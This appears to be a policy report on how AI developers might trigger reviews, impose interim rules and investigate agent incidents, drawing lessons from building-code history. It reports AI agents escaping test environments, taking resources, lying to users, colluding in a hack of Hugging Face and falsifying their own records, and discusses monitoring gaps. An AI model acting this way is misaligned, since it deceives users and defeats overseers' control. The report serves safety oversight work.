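METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR began collecting them for a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Overreach includes breaking out of a test environment or taking resources without permission, and deception includes lying to users or erasing evidence, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026).

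Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it.

The 44 cases cannot be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing those it thought most interesting from more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models, and companies supplied the other two anonymously. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

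| Trigger design | Which of the 44 it would probably catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harm caused | Few, and probably none of the 18 from METR's own evaluations | Nearly all misbehaviour during testing |
| Safeguard failed | Escapes from test environments and bypassed permissions | Invented results, where no safeguard covered them |
| Assumption disproved | All 44 or none, depending on the claim | Anything the safety case does not address |
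| Repeated minor events | Groups with a shared cause, perhaps including some of the 13 from Anthropic's Mythos Preview | The first event of its kind |

METR does not grade harm, so the first row is inferred from where the incidents came from. The third row depends on how the developer words its safety case. All 44 incidents are evidence against a claim that its agents do not knowingly exceed their instructions, but none clearly contradicts a claim that its monitors can detect such behaviour, because monitoring could have caught them all. A developer could satisfy the detection claim while its agents misbehaved more and more often, so a good safety case needs claims about both behaviour and detection.

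### A trigger list with owners and deadlines

No single design catches every incident and near miss, so the list below combines several and adds a trigger for outside warnings, which the Lakanal House case shows to be necessary. The framework can name a post for each entry, and an internal register can name the person who holds that post and a deputy. Opening a review means writing down the question, appointing a reviewer from outside the affected project and setting a date for a decision.

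| Trigger | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, theft of model weights, loss of control or real help with a weapon of mass destruction, even if nobody has confirmed harm | Head of security | Open a review within 24 hours |
| A safeguard named in the framework fails or someone bypasses it, even without harm | Head of safeguards | Open within three working days |
| An event or test result casts reasonable doubt on a claim in a safety case | A senior reviewer who did not write the case | Open within five working days |
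| Three events with the same suspected cause in 90 days, or a rate above the agreed tolerance | Manager of the incident log | Open within five working days of the third event or the breach |
| A serious incident or near miss involving another developer's similar model | Head of risk assessment | Open within ten working days of the first public account |
| A potentially severe event that fits no existing risk category or claim | Chief risk officer | Open within ten working days |
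| A regulator, outside tester or researcher recommends a change to the framework | Secretary to the board's safety committee | Accept or refuse each point in writing within 30 days, with a completion date for each one accepted |

The 24-hour deadline matches Ortega's limit for notifying the government. The other numbers are starting points that a developer would need to adjust to its size and workload, because no study establishes the right interval. A missed deadline should trigger an automatic report to the board, since an owner who is too busy to open a review may also be too busy to report the delay.

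The list of triggers could produce more reviews than staff can carry out. If each of the 100 or more cheating solutions that METR found took a reviewer two days, the work would fill most of a working year. Staff under that pressure would probably rush the reviews or stop reporting incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior* describes METR's proposal to log incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth. A developer can similarly record every event, spend a few minutes sorting each one, and open a single review for all those with the same suspected cause.

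The alternative is to raise the threshold, but this is risky when the only argument for it is that no harm followed earlier alerts. The near-miss experiments suggest that people will find this argument more convincing than they should. Before raising the threshold, the trigger's owner should have to show that the events this would exclude could not have led to serious harm under slightly different conditions.

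A review takes time and may delay a product, so staff have a reason to label an event as something that doesn't require one. After the Lakanal House fire, officials treated it as a case of builders breaking the rules, and so saw no urgent need to look at the rules themselves. In an AI company, the equivalent labels might be "expected behaviour in a test", "infrastructure fault" or "duplicate". These labels will often be correct, so a wrong one is hard to spot.

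The person who labels an event should therefore not work on the affected project, and should record which triggers they considered and why none applied. Someone independent can then audit a random sample of the dismissed events. If staff dismiss 200 events in a quarter and mislabel ten, a sample of 20 has about a 66 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, and a sample of 40 has about a 90 per cent chance. The auditor needs the original logs as well as the written summary, because a mislabelled event will seem correctly labelled if the summary leaves out the failed safeguard.

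## Acting before the cause is known: revision lag and interim rules

A review that opens on time can still take years to change a rule. The revision lag is the time from the first sign of a failure to the date a changed rule takes effect. It has six stages: someone notices the first sign, someone with the power to act recognises what it means, investigators look for the cause, someone proposes a new rule, the responsible body publishes it, and the rule takes effect.

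Each stage needs a different remedy. Review triggers help people recognize a problem sooner, and a quicker committee shortens the time from proposal to publication. An interim rule, a temporary requirement with an end date, can protect people before the investigation is finished.

American codes offer two well-dated cases, a nightclub fire in 2003 and an earthquake in 1994.

| Stage | Station nightclub fire | Northridge steel connections |
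|---|---|---|
| First signal | 20 February 2003, the fire itself | Failures in laboratory tests from 1969 onwards |
| Recognition | Within a week | Spring 1994, after the earthquake of 17 January |
| Investigation | 27 February 2003 to mid-2005 | 1994 to 2000 |
| Proposal of an interim rule | 13 March 2003 | By July 1994 |
| Publication | 25 July 2003 | 14 September 1994, in the model code |
| Entry into force | 14 August 2003 | 25 July 1994 in Los Angeles County, 1 August in the city |
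| Lasting rule | 2006 editions of the codes | Guidance in June 2000, a standard in 2005 |

In both cases an interim rule was in force long before the investigation ended. The city and county of Los Angeles acted before the model code changed.

### The Station nightclub fire

On 20 February 2003, a band's fireworks ignited the foam soundproofing of The Station, a nightclub in West Warwick, Rhode Island. More than 460 people had crowded into the single-storey wooden building, according to the International Code Council's *Remembering the Station Nightclub Fire*. The fire killed 100 of them. The same month, a crowd crush at the E2 nightclub in Chicago killed 21 people.

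The NFPA held a public forum in Boston on 13 March, three weeks after the fire, followed by a special meeting of its committee on places of assembly. Victims' relatives and fire chiefs from around the country spoke, according to Biechman (2003), then an NFPA vice president. The Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NFPA Acts Quickly to Address Nightclub Disasters* reported that the committee began work on three interim amendments and set up a task force to decide how large a club must be before it needs sprinklers. Security Systems News' *R.I. fires sparks sprinkler debate* (2003) reported that seven amendments to two codes were awaiting a decision by late July.

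The NFPA's Standards Council issued the amendments on 25 July, and they took effect 20 days later, 175 days after the fire. They required sprinklers in all new nightclubs and in existing ones that hold more than 100 people. They also required crowd managers at all places of assembly, regular exit inspections at existing nightclubs, and a safety evaluation before more than 250 people could attend an event with general admission.

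NIST opened its own investigation a week after the fire. Insurance Journal (2005) reported NIST's recommendations on 1 July 2005, almost two years after the amendments took effect. The NFPA could act sooner because its amendments did not depend on a full account of the cause. The International Code Council attributes the consequences of the fire largely to code violations, particularly the wall material and the use of fireworks indoors without proper precautions, but sprinklers offer some protection whichever rule an owner has broken.

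The International Code Council followed its ordinary procedure and, in the 2006 edition of its codes, lowered the sprinkler threshold for nightclubs and similar venues from 300 occupants to 100, the same number the NFPA had chosen in 2003. The match is modest evidence that acting quickly did not make the NFPA's rule less accurate, although the Council probably knew of the NFPA's figure.

Even after an amendment takes effect, states may be slow to adopt it, and compliance can take years. The US Army treated the amendments as binding on its own clubs. In January 2004, the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Tentative Interim Amendments (TIA) 03-1 to 03-5, NFPA Life Safety Code* (2004) required crowd managers and exit inspections immediately, but gave the Army until 30 September 2006, more than three and a half years after the fire, to award contracts for sprinklers. Similarly, an AI developer might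 cut a test environment's network access within hours but would need longer to build a better environment. An interim rule can require the first while engineers work on the second.

### How a Tentative Interim Amendment works

The NFPA calls its interim rules Tentative Interim Amendments. A submitter provides the new wording, a technical justification and a reason why the change cannot wait for the next edition. The NFPA publishes the proposal for comment, and the responsible technical committee votes separately on whether the change has technical merit and whether it is an emergency. According to the NFPA, three-quarters of the voting members must agree on both questions, so eight members of a 30-person committee can block an amendment. The Standards Council then reviews the votes and public comments and decides whether to issue the amendment.

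Under the ordinary procedure, a motion to amend a draft at the NFPA's Technical Session needs only a simple majority, according to PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development*. A higher threshold for emergency changes is reasonable, because the public and the committee have less time to find mistakes.

An amendment is effective only until the next edition. It automatically becomes a proposal for that edition and goes through the full procedure, as the NFPA (2017) explains in its newsletter. The committee can then confirm, alter or drop it. The nightclub amendments became permanent in the 2006 editions of three NFPA codes, according to *Case Study Nightclub Fires* (2021).

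The emergency test can be lenient in practice. In *NFPA 1 Proposed Tentative Interim Amendment (TIA) No. 1711*, Yee (2023) asked a committee to vote on updating battery storage passages that the fire code had copied from another standard. The stated emergency was an error or omission overlooked during the regular revision. Committee members had to vote by 2 June, 40 days before public comments closed, although the Standards Council would see the comments before deciding.

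A proposed NFPA amendment from September 2017 has log number 1287, and one from April 2026 has number 1901, according to Health Facilities Management's *NFPA weekly update*. If the NFPA numbers proposals in sequence, it receives about 70 a year for its more than 300 codes. A developer that copies the procedure should handle corrections to wording separately, because staff may otherwise come to see emergency proposals as paperwork.

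### The Northridge steel connections

Before the Northridge earthquake of 17 January 1994, engineers considered welded steel frames among the most reliable structures for resisting earthquakes. In these frames, the beams are supposed to bend and absorb the energy of the shaking while the connections between beams and columns hold. From 1988, the Uniform Building Code, which nearly all of California used, let designers choose one standard connection without supplying calculations or test results.

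The earthquake cracked many of these connections. No steel frame collapsed, and ceilings and fireproofing hid the cracks, so many early inspections found only minor damage. Welding contractors on unfinished buildings discovered the problem first, according to Reis and Bonowitz in *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*.

Signs of the problem had appeared much earlier. Youssef, Bonowitz and Gross (1995), in *A Survey of Steel Moment-Resisting Frame Buildings*, reviewed tests published between 1969 and 1993. Most of the test programmes had produced some impressive results, but all had also produced some unacceptable connection failures. The survey notes that this pattern is easier to see in hindsight. Earthquakes in 1992 had also cracked connections in a building in Big Bear Lake, but nobody studied the building in detail until after Northridge. Measured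 from the first of those tests, recognizing the problem took about 25 years, several times as long as getting from recognition to the final guidance.

Los Angeles issued new welding requirements on 18 March 1994, 60 days after the earthquake, and revised them in May. By April, engineers had confirmed damage in about 50 steel frames, but builders kept using the old connection through the spring because building departments lacked both the authority and enough data to impose a moratorium. On 21 July, 185 days after the earthquake, the city council gave its building department emergency powers. The county suspended use of the connection on 25 July, and the city did so on 1 August.

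On 14 September, the International Conference of Building Officials removed the connection from its Uniform Building Code. The cause was still unknown. According to Youssef and colleagues, there was no conclusive evidence that any single factor in design, construction or ground motion was consistently responsible.

The code now required designers to show by tests or calculations that their connection was strong and flexible enough, instead of approving another one for them to use, but there was no agreed standard for passing. Six months later, in March 1995, California's Division of the State Architect issued one of the earliest sets of test requirements and pass marks. In August 1995, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) published interim guidelines for inspecting, repairing and designing steel frames, which became the de facto standard for repairs, according to FEMA's *Building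 Code Lessons From the 1994 Northridge Earthquake*. A second update followed in August 1999, according to the SAC Joint Venture's *Developments in Design and Construction Issues*.

FEMA's final guidance for new buildings, *Recommended Seismic Design Criteria for New Steel Moment-Frame Buildings*, appeared in June 2000 with a new set of approved connections, nearly six years after the old connection had left the code. Designers still lacked a full replacement. According to Modern Steel Construction (2014), designing steel moment frames to code in regions of high earthquake risk became practical again only with a 2005 standard.

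The NFPA and the Los Angeles officials both issued interim rules without knowing the cause. The NFPA added protection to clubs that could keep operating. Los Angeles withdrew an approval, so designers who wanted to keep using steel frames had to prove that their connections were adequate without knowing how much evidence would be enough. A developer that suspends a type of test or deployment after an incident should therefore publish the conditions for resuming it when the suspension begins.

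### How far AI models advance during a delay

A lag of several years matters more when the regulated technology changes quickly. METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) over a delay of *t* months.

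| Delay | Months | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 26 May to 18 August 2026 (84 days) | 2.8 | 0.77 | 1.7-fold |
| Station fire to interim rule in force (175 days) | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3-fold |
| Northridge earthquake to change in the model code (240 days) | 7.9 | 2.2 | 4.6-fold |
| One three-year code cycle | 36 | 10 | 1,024-fold |

If the best model at the start could complete a 10-hour task, the best model 84 days later could complete a 17-hour task. After three years, the best model could complete a task of more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

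OpenAI disclosed its pause in training 84 days after the first internal warning. The company took 55 of those days, about two-thirds, to recognise the problem and block the evaluation. A procedure for interim rules would not have shortened that part of the delay. Going by METR's trend, the length of tasks AI models can complete has more than tripled since the first warning, while the Preparedness Framework has apparently stayed the same.

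The thousandfold figure assumes that the current rate will hold for three years. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. It estimated growth before 2024 at about threefold a year, which would give only a 27-fold increase over three years. The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

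Growth could also speed up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. The 3.6-month figure may already reflect some of that acceleration. Whichever estimate is right, a framework revised every three years would mostly govern models much more capable than those its authors had tested.

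These figures measure capability, so a model that can complete tasks 1.7 times as long is not necessarily 1.7 times as dangerous. METR's trend is based largely on software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and models do less well at work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

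Risk also depends on who can use a model, how well its safeguards work and how prepared its potential victims are. A small gain in capability could raise risk sharply if it lets a model complete an attack it previously could not. Risk could also fall while capability rises, if safeguards improve faster. The arithmetic is more useful for estimating how quickly evidence goes out of date. If a developer takes 175 days to write a rule, the test results it started with may describe models with a third of the time horizon of current models.

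### The costs of acting in haste

People who write a rule before they know the cause of a failure may write a poor one. After the Northridge earthquake, some of the early evidence was wrong. Inspectors counted certain weld flaws as earthquake damage until researchers showed that the flaws were older. Reis and Bonowitz report that these flaws made up about two-thirds of the supposed damage. Some people probably also misread a list of buildings due for inspection as a list of damaged buildings.

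Later data were less alarming. Of 155 buildings with enough inspected connections to judge, 65 had no connection damage. Reis and Bonowitz think it unlikely that more than four or five, about 3 per cent, would have counted as hazardous under the 2000 guidelines.

The new testing requirement that came with the suspension also effectively made these frames impractical for new buildings, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Welded Steel Moment Resisting Frames*. Projects on tight schedules could not wait for tests, and a failed test could mean a redesign, so developers turned to other types of structure. By late 1996 there were enough successful tests for some engineers to cite them in support of new designs. But many researchers had used the same very large beams and columns as the first tests, so the results were less helpful for buildings with smaller ones.

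Los Angeles required repairs before anyone had proved a repair standard, and the cost of repairs rose. When the city had earlier required owners to strengthen old masonry buildings, costs fell as contractors gained experience.

Even so, the decision to suspend the connection looks sound. Inspectors found widespread poor welding, which Reis and Bonowitz do not think anyone exaggerated. Even if the later counts were inflated, the 50 or so damaged frames confirmed by April were enough to show that designers should not rely on the connection without further evidence. Each month without a suspension would have added buildings with a suspect connection that might stand for decades, whereas a postponed project could still go ahead later. The main failing was that officials had not prepared a way for designers to resume.

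The same reasoning applies to AI. A developer can resume a paused training run, but it cannot reliably recall model weights once other people have copied them. Adopting a rule quickly is therefore easier to justify when the rule delays an irreversible step than when it makes a lasting change itself, such as deleting logs that investigators would need.

Critics of interim rules also worry that they become permanent. The Station amendments became permanent, but only after a committee reconsidered them under the full procedure. A rule introduced after Northridge is a more troubling example, though it was never labelled interim. Some of the first damage found was in a five-storey building whose frames each had a single bay, leaving few connections to share the load. Partly because of such early findings, code writers in 1996 and 1997 introduced a factor that rewarded structures with more redundancy.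 For a typical low-rise office, it effectively required 12 to 16 rigid connections in each direction on every floor.

Later work on the earthquake data found no useful correlation between redundancy and damage. By then the factor was part of the regular building codes, where it remained in 2000. Code writers had other reasons for wanting redundancy, so the rule may still have been worthwhile. But they had based a lasting rule partly on a provisional finding. If they had marked that part of the justification as interim, someone would have had to check it against the later data.

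At AI companies, a useful interim rule may also lapse too soon. Monitoring uses computing power and restrictions slow research, so staff may wait for the rule to expire. A developer therefore needs a way to ensure that someone decides whether to keep the rule before it does.

### What an interim rule should contain

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 September that an AI agent has reached the internet from a sealed test environment, and nobody knows how. The developer could impose the following rule that day, while investigators look for the cause.

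| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | No evaluation in which a model uses tools may have outbound network access. The rule covers outside testers but not customers' use of released models |
| Owner | The head of safeguards imposes the rule and approves any exceptions in writing |
| Expiry date | 30 November, 90 days later |
| Evidence needed to keep it | Investigators have not ruled out a repeat by the same route, or the replacement safeguard has not passed an agreed number of reruns |

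A rule that covers only the places where something has already gone wrong will produce little evidence about anywhere else. When Los Angeles drafted its order to inspect steel frames, officials reduced the number of buildings it might affect from about 1,000 to 300 for political reasons, by limiting the order to areas where inspectors had already found serious damage. This left out the downtown towers, where Reis and Bonowitz note that nobody may have found damage because there had been so little inspection. A developer that can restrict only the model that misbehaved can still search the logs of a random sample of other models' runs for the same behaviour.

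Before an incident happens, someone needs to have the authority to impose interim rules, as the months that Los Angeles lost in 1994 show. California later passed a law allowing its Building Standards Commission to adopt emergency rules outside the regular cycle. An AI framework can similarly name the post that may impose an interim rule. As with a review, someone outside the affected project should decide when to lift the rule.

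**Expiry date.** On METR's current trend, the time horizon grows about 1.8-fold in 90 days and tenfold in a year. An interim rule that lasted a year could therefore govern models very different from the one that prompted it. If nobody has made a decision by 30 November, the rule should continue for one further period of 90 days, with an automatic report to the board. Otherwise, the developer could drop a burdensome safeguard by doing nothing. Any extension beyond that should need the same approval as a permanent change to the framework, so that the rule doesn't become permanent by default.

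The developer should define a repeat before anyone starts counting, so that it does not mistake old flaws for new failures, as the inspectors did after Northridge. It also needs enough reruns. If the agent stays contained in 100 reruns with a new safeguard, the true escape rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a 3 per cent rate would produce 100 clean runs in a row about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). It would take about 300 clean reruns to lower that upper limit to 1 per cent. At a 1 per cent rate, a developer that runs 1,000 such tests a month could still expect ten escapes a month, so it may need thousands of reruns, or a second safeguard, before it restores network access.

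A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so the owner should also ask the investigators how the agent got out. If they cannot explain it by the expiry date, the developer should keep the network restriction through the extension, even if every rerun was clean.

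## Investigating the failure and turning findings into recommendations

An interim rule gives investigators time to find the cause, but they also need evidence, which the people who hold it may be reluctant to share. The first investigators of the 2001 World Trade Center collapses could not subpoena documents. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in May 2002 described bureaucratic confusion and excessive restrictions on information, according to Building Design+Construction's *Congress hears findings, but more answers sought*. Five months later, a new law gave NIST the power to demand evidence.

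### How NIST investigates a building failure

The U.S. Congress's *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) allows NIST to send a team to investigate a building failure that killed many people or had "significant potential" to do so. The Act therefore covers near misses as well as disasters. NIST should deploy the team within 48 hours where practicable, and the team must include outside experts and at least one NIST employee. Its members may enter the site, inspect any related record and remove materials. NIST's director can subpoena witnesses and evidence, and a court can punish anyone who refuses to comply.

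The team looks for technical causes, and NIST does not make findings of fault, responsibility or negligence. An earlier law barred litigants from using NIST's reports on structural failures in lawsuits for damages, and the Act extended that protection to the new teams' reports. Owners and engineers therefore have less reason to withhold information. However, if the Attorney General suspects a crime, the team must let law enforcement take the lead.

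The team must publish its report within 90 days of completing the investigation, but the Act sets no deadline for completing it. NIST must then promote the recommendations and tell Congress each year how far others have carried them out, but it cannot require anyone to adopt them. Investigators can therefore recommend what the evidence supports and let the bodies that write the codes decide whether a change is worth its cost.

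### From the World Trade Center findings to the building code

NIST investigated the World Trade Center collapses for three years and published 30 recommendations in 2005. NIST's *Model Codes Affected by the Recommendations* linked 28 of them to the International Building Code, the International Code Council's main code. Someone still had to turn each recommendation into precise wording. The Council had set up a committee on terrorism-resistant buildings before NIST finished, and later assigned a second committee to the work. By the 2007/2008 hearings, at least four proposals dealt with impact-resistant walls and enclosures alone, according to the International Code Council's *CTC NIST WTC related code changes*.

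In September 2008, seven years after the attacks, the Council approved 23 changes based on the recommendations and rejected nine, NIST reported. The Council approved 17 more in May 2010 (NIST, 2010). These totals are a poor measure of how much of NIST's advice the Council accepted, because one recommendation could lead to many changes. The status table in NIST (2011) lists about ten changes under a single recommendation on elevators for firefighters.

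| What NIST recommended | Result by 2011 |
|---|---|
| Give the whole structural frame the fire rating usually required for columns | Adopted |
| Design tall buildings for timely full evacuation | Adopted in part, with an extra stairway in buildings over 420 feet (128 metres) |
| Prevent progressive collapse, in which one local failure spreads through a building | Altered. Some tall buildings need stronger ties between structural members, but the rule is "not intended to prevent progressive collapse" |
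| Protect stairways so that they survive an emergency | Altered. Enclosures in some tall buildings must resist moderate impacts |
| Set a national standard for wind tunnel tests | Refused as a code requirement in 2008, though NIST published software and data |
| Make owners keep design documents and test data for the life of the building | No outcome listed |

NIST's announcement of the 2008 vote lists the subjects of the nine refusals but not the reasons. The International Code Council's committees wanted "ample technical justification" for major changes, according to the Council's *The International Building Code since 9/11*. They also recommended some structural proposals to the engineers who write structural standards, so a refusal could mean that a proposal belonged in another document. When a committee disapproves a proposal, the Council publishes a reason, as in the hearing results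 for its *International Building Code*, so the proposer can respond to it next time.

The Building Owners and Managers Association (BOMA) objected mainly to the cost. It complained that supporters of the changes had supplied no cost-benefit analysis and little or no evidence of extra safety, according to Buildings, a trade magazine. One proposal would have required two additional firefighters' elevators in every building over 75 feet tall. The Council settled on one, in buildings over 120 feet, and has since raised the number to two. BOMA also helped defeat a proposal for blast-resistant stair enclosures, Buildings reported.

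But BOMA failed to remove the requirement for an extra stairway, even with support from the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings. One of the agency's fire safety engineers accepted that the stairway would speed evacuation but asked "at what economic cost to society?", according to Government Executive's *GSA vs. NIST on Building Codes* (2008). The Council kept the requirement, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Efforts to water down sprinkler codes fall short*. It appears to have partly reversed itself on stair width. It required wider stairs in large new buildings with sprinklers, then restored the earlier width for those that also have a voice alarm system.

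An AI developer decides whether to accept recommendations about its own incident, whereas the council that refused some of NIST's proposals did not own the towers. NIST addressed a similar problem with building owners who are not bound by any local building code. It recommended that an independent party certify the safety of their buildings and that the owners not approve their own compliance. NIST's 2011 table lists no outcome for that recommendation either.

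### Five years to explain the Surfside collapse

Champlain Towers South, a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, partly collapsed on 24 June 2021, killing 98 people. NIST (2026) published its technical findings on 22 June 2026, almost five years later. Its team examined two dozen scenarios for the collapse and concluded that two connections between garage columns and the pool deck had failed in early June 2021. Over the next three weeks, the load shifted to neighbouring connections that were too weak to carry it.

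The building had too little spare strength from the start. Its design departed severely from the codes of the day, the codes had some limitations, and the builders departed from the drawings. Later additions and corrosion reduced the spare strength further. As at Lakanal House, some of these causes were breaches of the rules, which stricter checking could catch, and others were weaknesses in the rules, which only a revision can fix.

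NIST delayed its draft report from 2025 to 2026 because of complications with interviews, public records, personnel and tests of slabs and columns, according to ENR's *NIST report on Champlain Towers collapse delayed to 2026*. Other NIST investigations have taken between two and a half and six years, the Miami Herald reported. NIST published its findings in June, but the team had not yet written the final report, which will contain its recommendations. Victims' families said the findings were not enough, according to Scripps News' *Five years after Florida condo collapse, victims' families still seeking answers* (2026).

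An AI developer cannot wait that long, but it can publish preliminary findings during the investigation, as NIST does. It could revise the relevant part of its framework as soon as investigators confirm a finding and leave the rest under an interim rule.

### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry at OpenAI

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach took 28 days from agreement to publication. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also describes the terms of the inquiry in unusual detail.

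OpenAI defined the period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the assignment as covering only 7 to 13 July. The security alert of 27 June fell within the official period, but almost all the transcripts were from at least ten days after it.

The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions about the models and their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking test itself had contributed. It excluded how the conduct arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the company's own investigation and planned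 remedies.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, all selected by its staff. To check how complete this set was, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages between agents and tried to identify which agent had written each. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI then ran a larger check and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. When they repeated the test with the fuller set, they matched 99 of 100 messages to an agent.

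On the third visit, the extra data showed that some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. A report based on the first two visits would have missed this. An outside investigator should therefore measure how complete the evidence is before drawing conclusions from it, and publish that measurement.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They saw no specific case of it lying but were not confident that they would have detected lying. They also could not run the main research model, which was responsible for most of the activity and which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post also titled *Brief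 independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the activity at roughly 5 per cent.

### Whether the inquiry was independent

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the investigators' private version contained more than 100. The investigators state in the published version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

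| | NIST | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Duties set by law | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Evidence | Subpoenas and right of entry | Data supplied by OpenAI, partly on request |
| Funding | Federal funds | No payment, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| Control of the report | NIST publishes, and may withhold information that could endanger the public | OpenAI could redact non-public information |

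The flyingpenguin blog post *METR DFIR Role* argues that placing investigators inside the company is itself the conflict of interest. It notes that OpenAI chose the period, assembled the data, supplied the computing credits, hosted the investigators and held the right to redact. The post also objects that a participant in the incident served as the analyst, and that policymakers received a claim they could not check by replaying the evidence. Another difficulty is that METR needs companies' goodwill to carry out similar inquiries in future.

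Wijk and colleagues partly concede that last point. They write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers, and that this affected their judgement calls when drafting and redacting it. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly and sharing more data when asked, and call the exercise a strong precedent.

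As the critics say, this investigation was not independent in the way a NIST investigation is. Its account of what the agents did from 7 to 13 July still looks fairly reliable, because the investigators tested the completeness of their data and disclosed the main weaknesses. But readers depend on OpenAI's own report for what someone revising a safety framework most needs to know: why the safeguards failed, why staff did not connect the warnings and whether the proposed remedies would work. OpenAI says it brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but a company's adviser is not as independent as a public investigator.

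Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in September 2026. The same terms matter in that agreement: who chooses the period and the data, whether the investigators can run the models, and who has the final say over the text.

### What an AI investigation must answer

The Decoder summarises METR's proposed list of questions for investigations, which is broader than the list OpenAI agreed to. The table groups METR's questions with the evidence that could answer them and the records a developer would need to keep.

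| Question | Evidence | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| What did the models do, and on what instructions? | Complete transcripts and staff interviews | Prompts, reasoning and actions, with the time of each action |
| Which safeguards were active, and why did they fail? | Settings and alert histories | The settings for each run, every alert and what staff decided about it |
| Why did the model act as it did? | Reruns under changed conditions and analysis of its internal activity | A working copy of the model and its test environment |
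| Did training cause the conduct? | Earlier versions of the model, training tasks and rewards | Saved versions, training data and scores |
| Could it happen elsewhere or be worse? | Searches of other runs and tests with higher stakes | Logs from comparable runs, including those without an alert |
| Would the proposed remedy work? | Reruns with and without it | All results, including failures |

The model's reason for breaking a rule affects which remedy will work, and the bad action alone does not show what that reason was. The article *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a simple text filter, which may be enough if the model broke the rule for an innocent reason, such as confusion. If the model was deliberately subverting the rule, it would get round the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

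A model's written reasoning is not enough to diagnose an incident either. In July 2026, Anthropic based its diagnosis of several cybersecurity incidents on what Claude had said it believed. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the company corrected that diagnosis in September and regretted "making such strong claims about what Claude believed" on that evidence. For the corrected diagnosis, Anthropic generated new continuations of the transcripts, questioned the model outside the original setting and examined its internal activity. One of the faults it identified was recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. A framework revised in July would have relied on a diagnosis that Anthropic corrected about two months later.

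**Testing whether training was the cause.** METR wants investigators to find out whether the misconduct appeared suddenly and whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened it. Investigators could start by testing versions of the model saved during training on the incident scenario. If the model breaks the rules in 2 per cent of trials before a stage of training and 12 per cent afterwards, that stage probably contributed, but it may have included thousands of different tasks.

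An ablation test can narrow the search. The developer repeats the training without one suspect group of tasks and compares the results. If the rate after training is 4 per cent instead of 12, those tasks account for about eight of the ten percentage points by which it had risen. Repeating the training of a frontier model is expensive, so investigators may have to use a smaller model or repeat only the last stage, which would make the result less certain. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigation is still worth doing, because a new containment rule alone would leave the cause in place for the model's successors.

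Developers should record the time of each action when it happens and keep a copy of the log where the agents cannot alter it. OpenAI's transcripts did not include these times, and the company said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from other clues. In tests against known times, the estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours, which could reverse the apparent order of an alert and a breach.

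The model is also evidence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main research model after the incident, which reduced the danger but prevented the investigators from reproducing its behaviour. A developer can keep an encrypted copy and agree in advance on the conditions under which investigators may run it on isolated computers. At Surfside, NIST dealt with a similar conflict by working with first responders to preserve evidence without interfering with the rescue.

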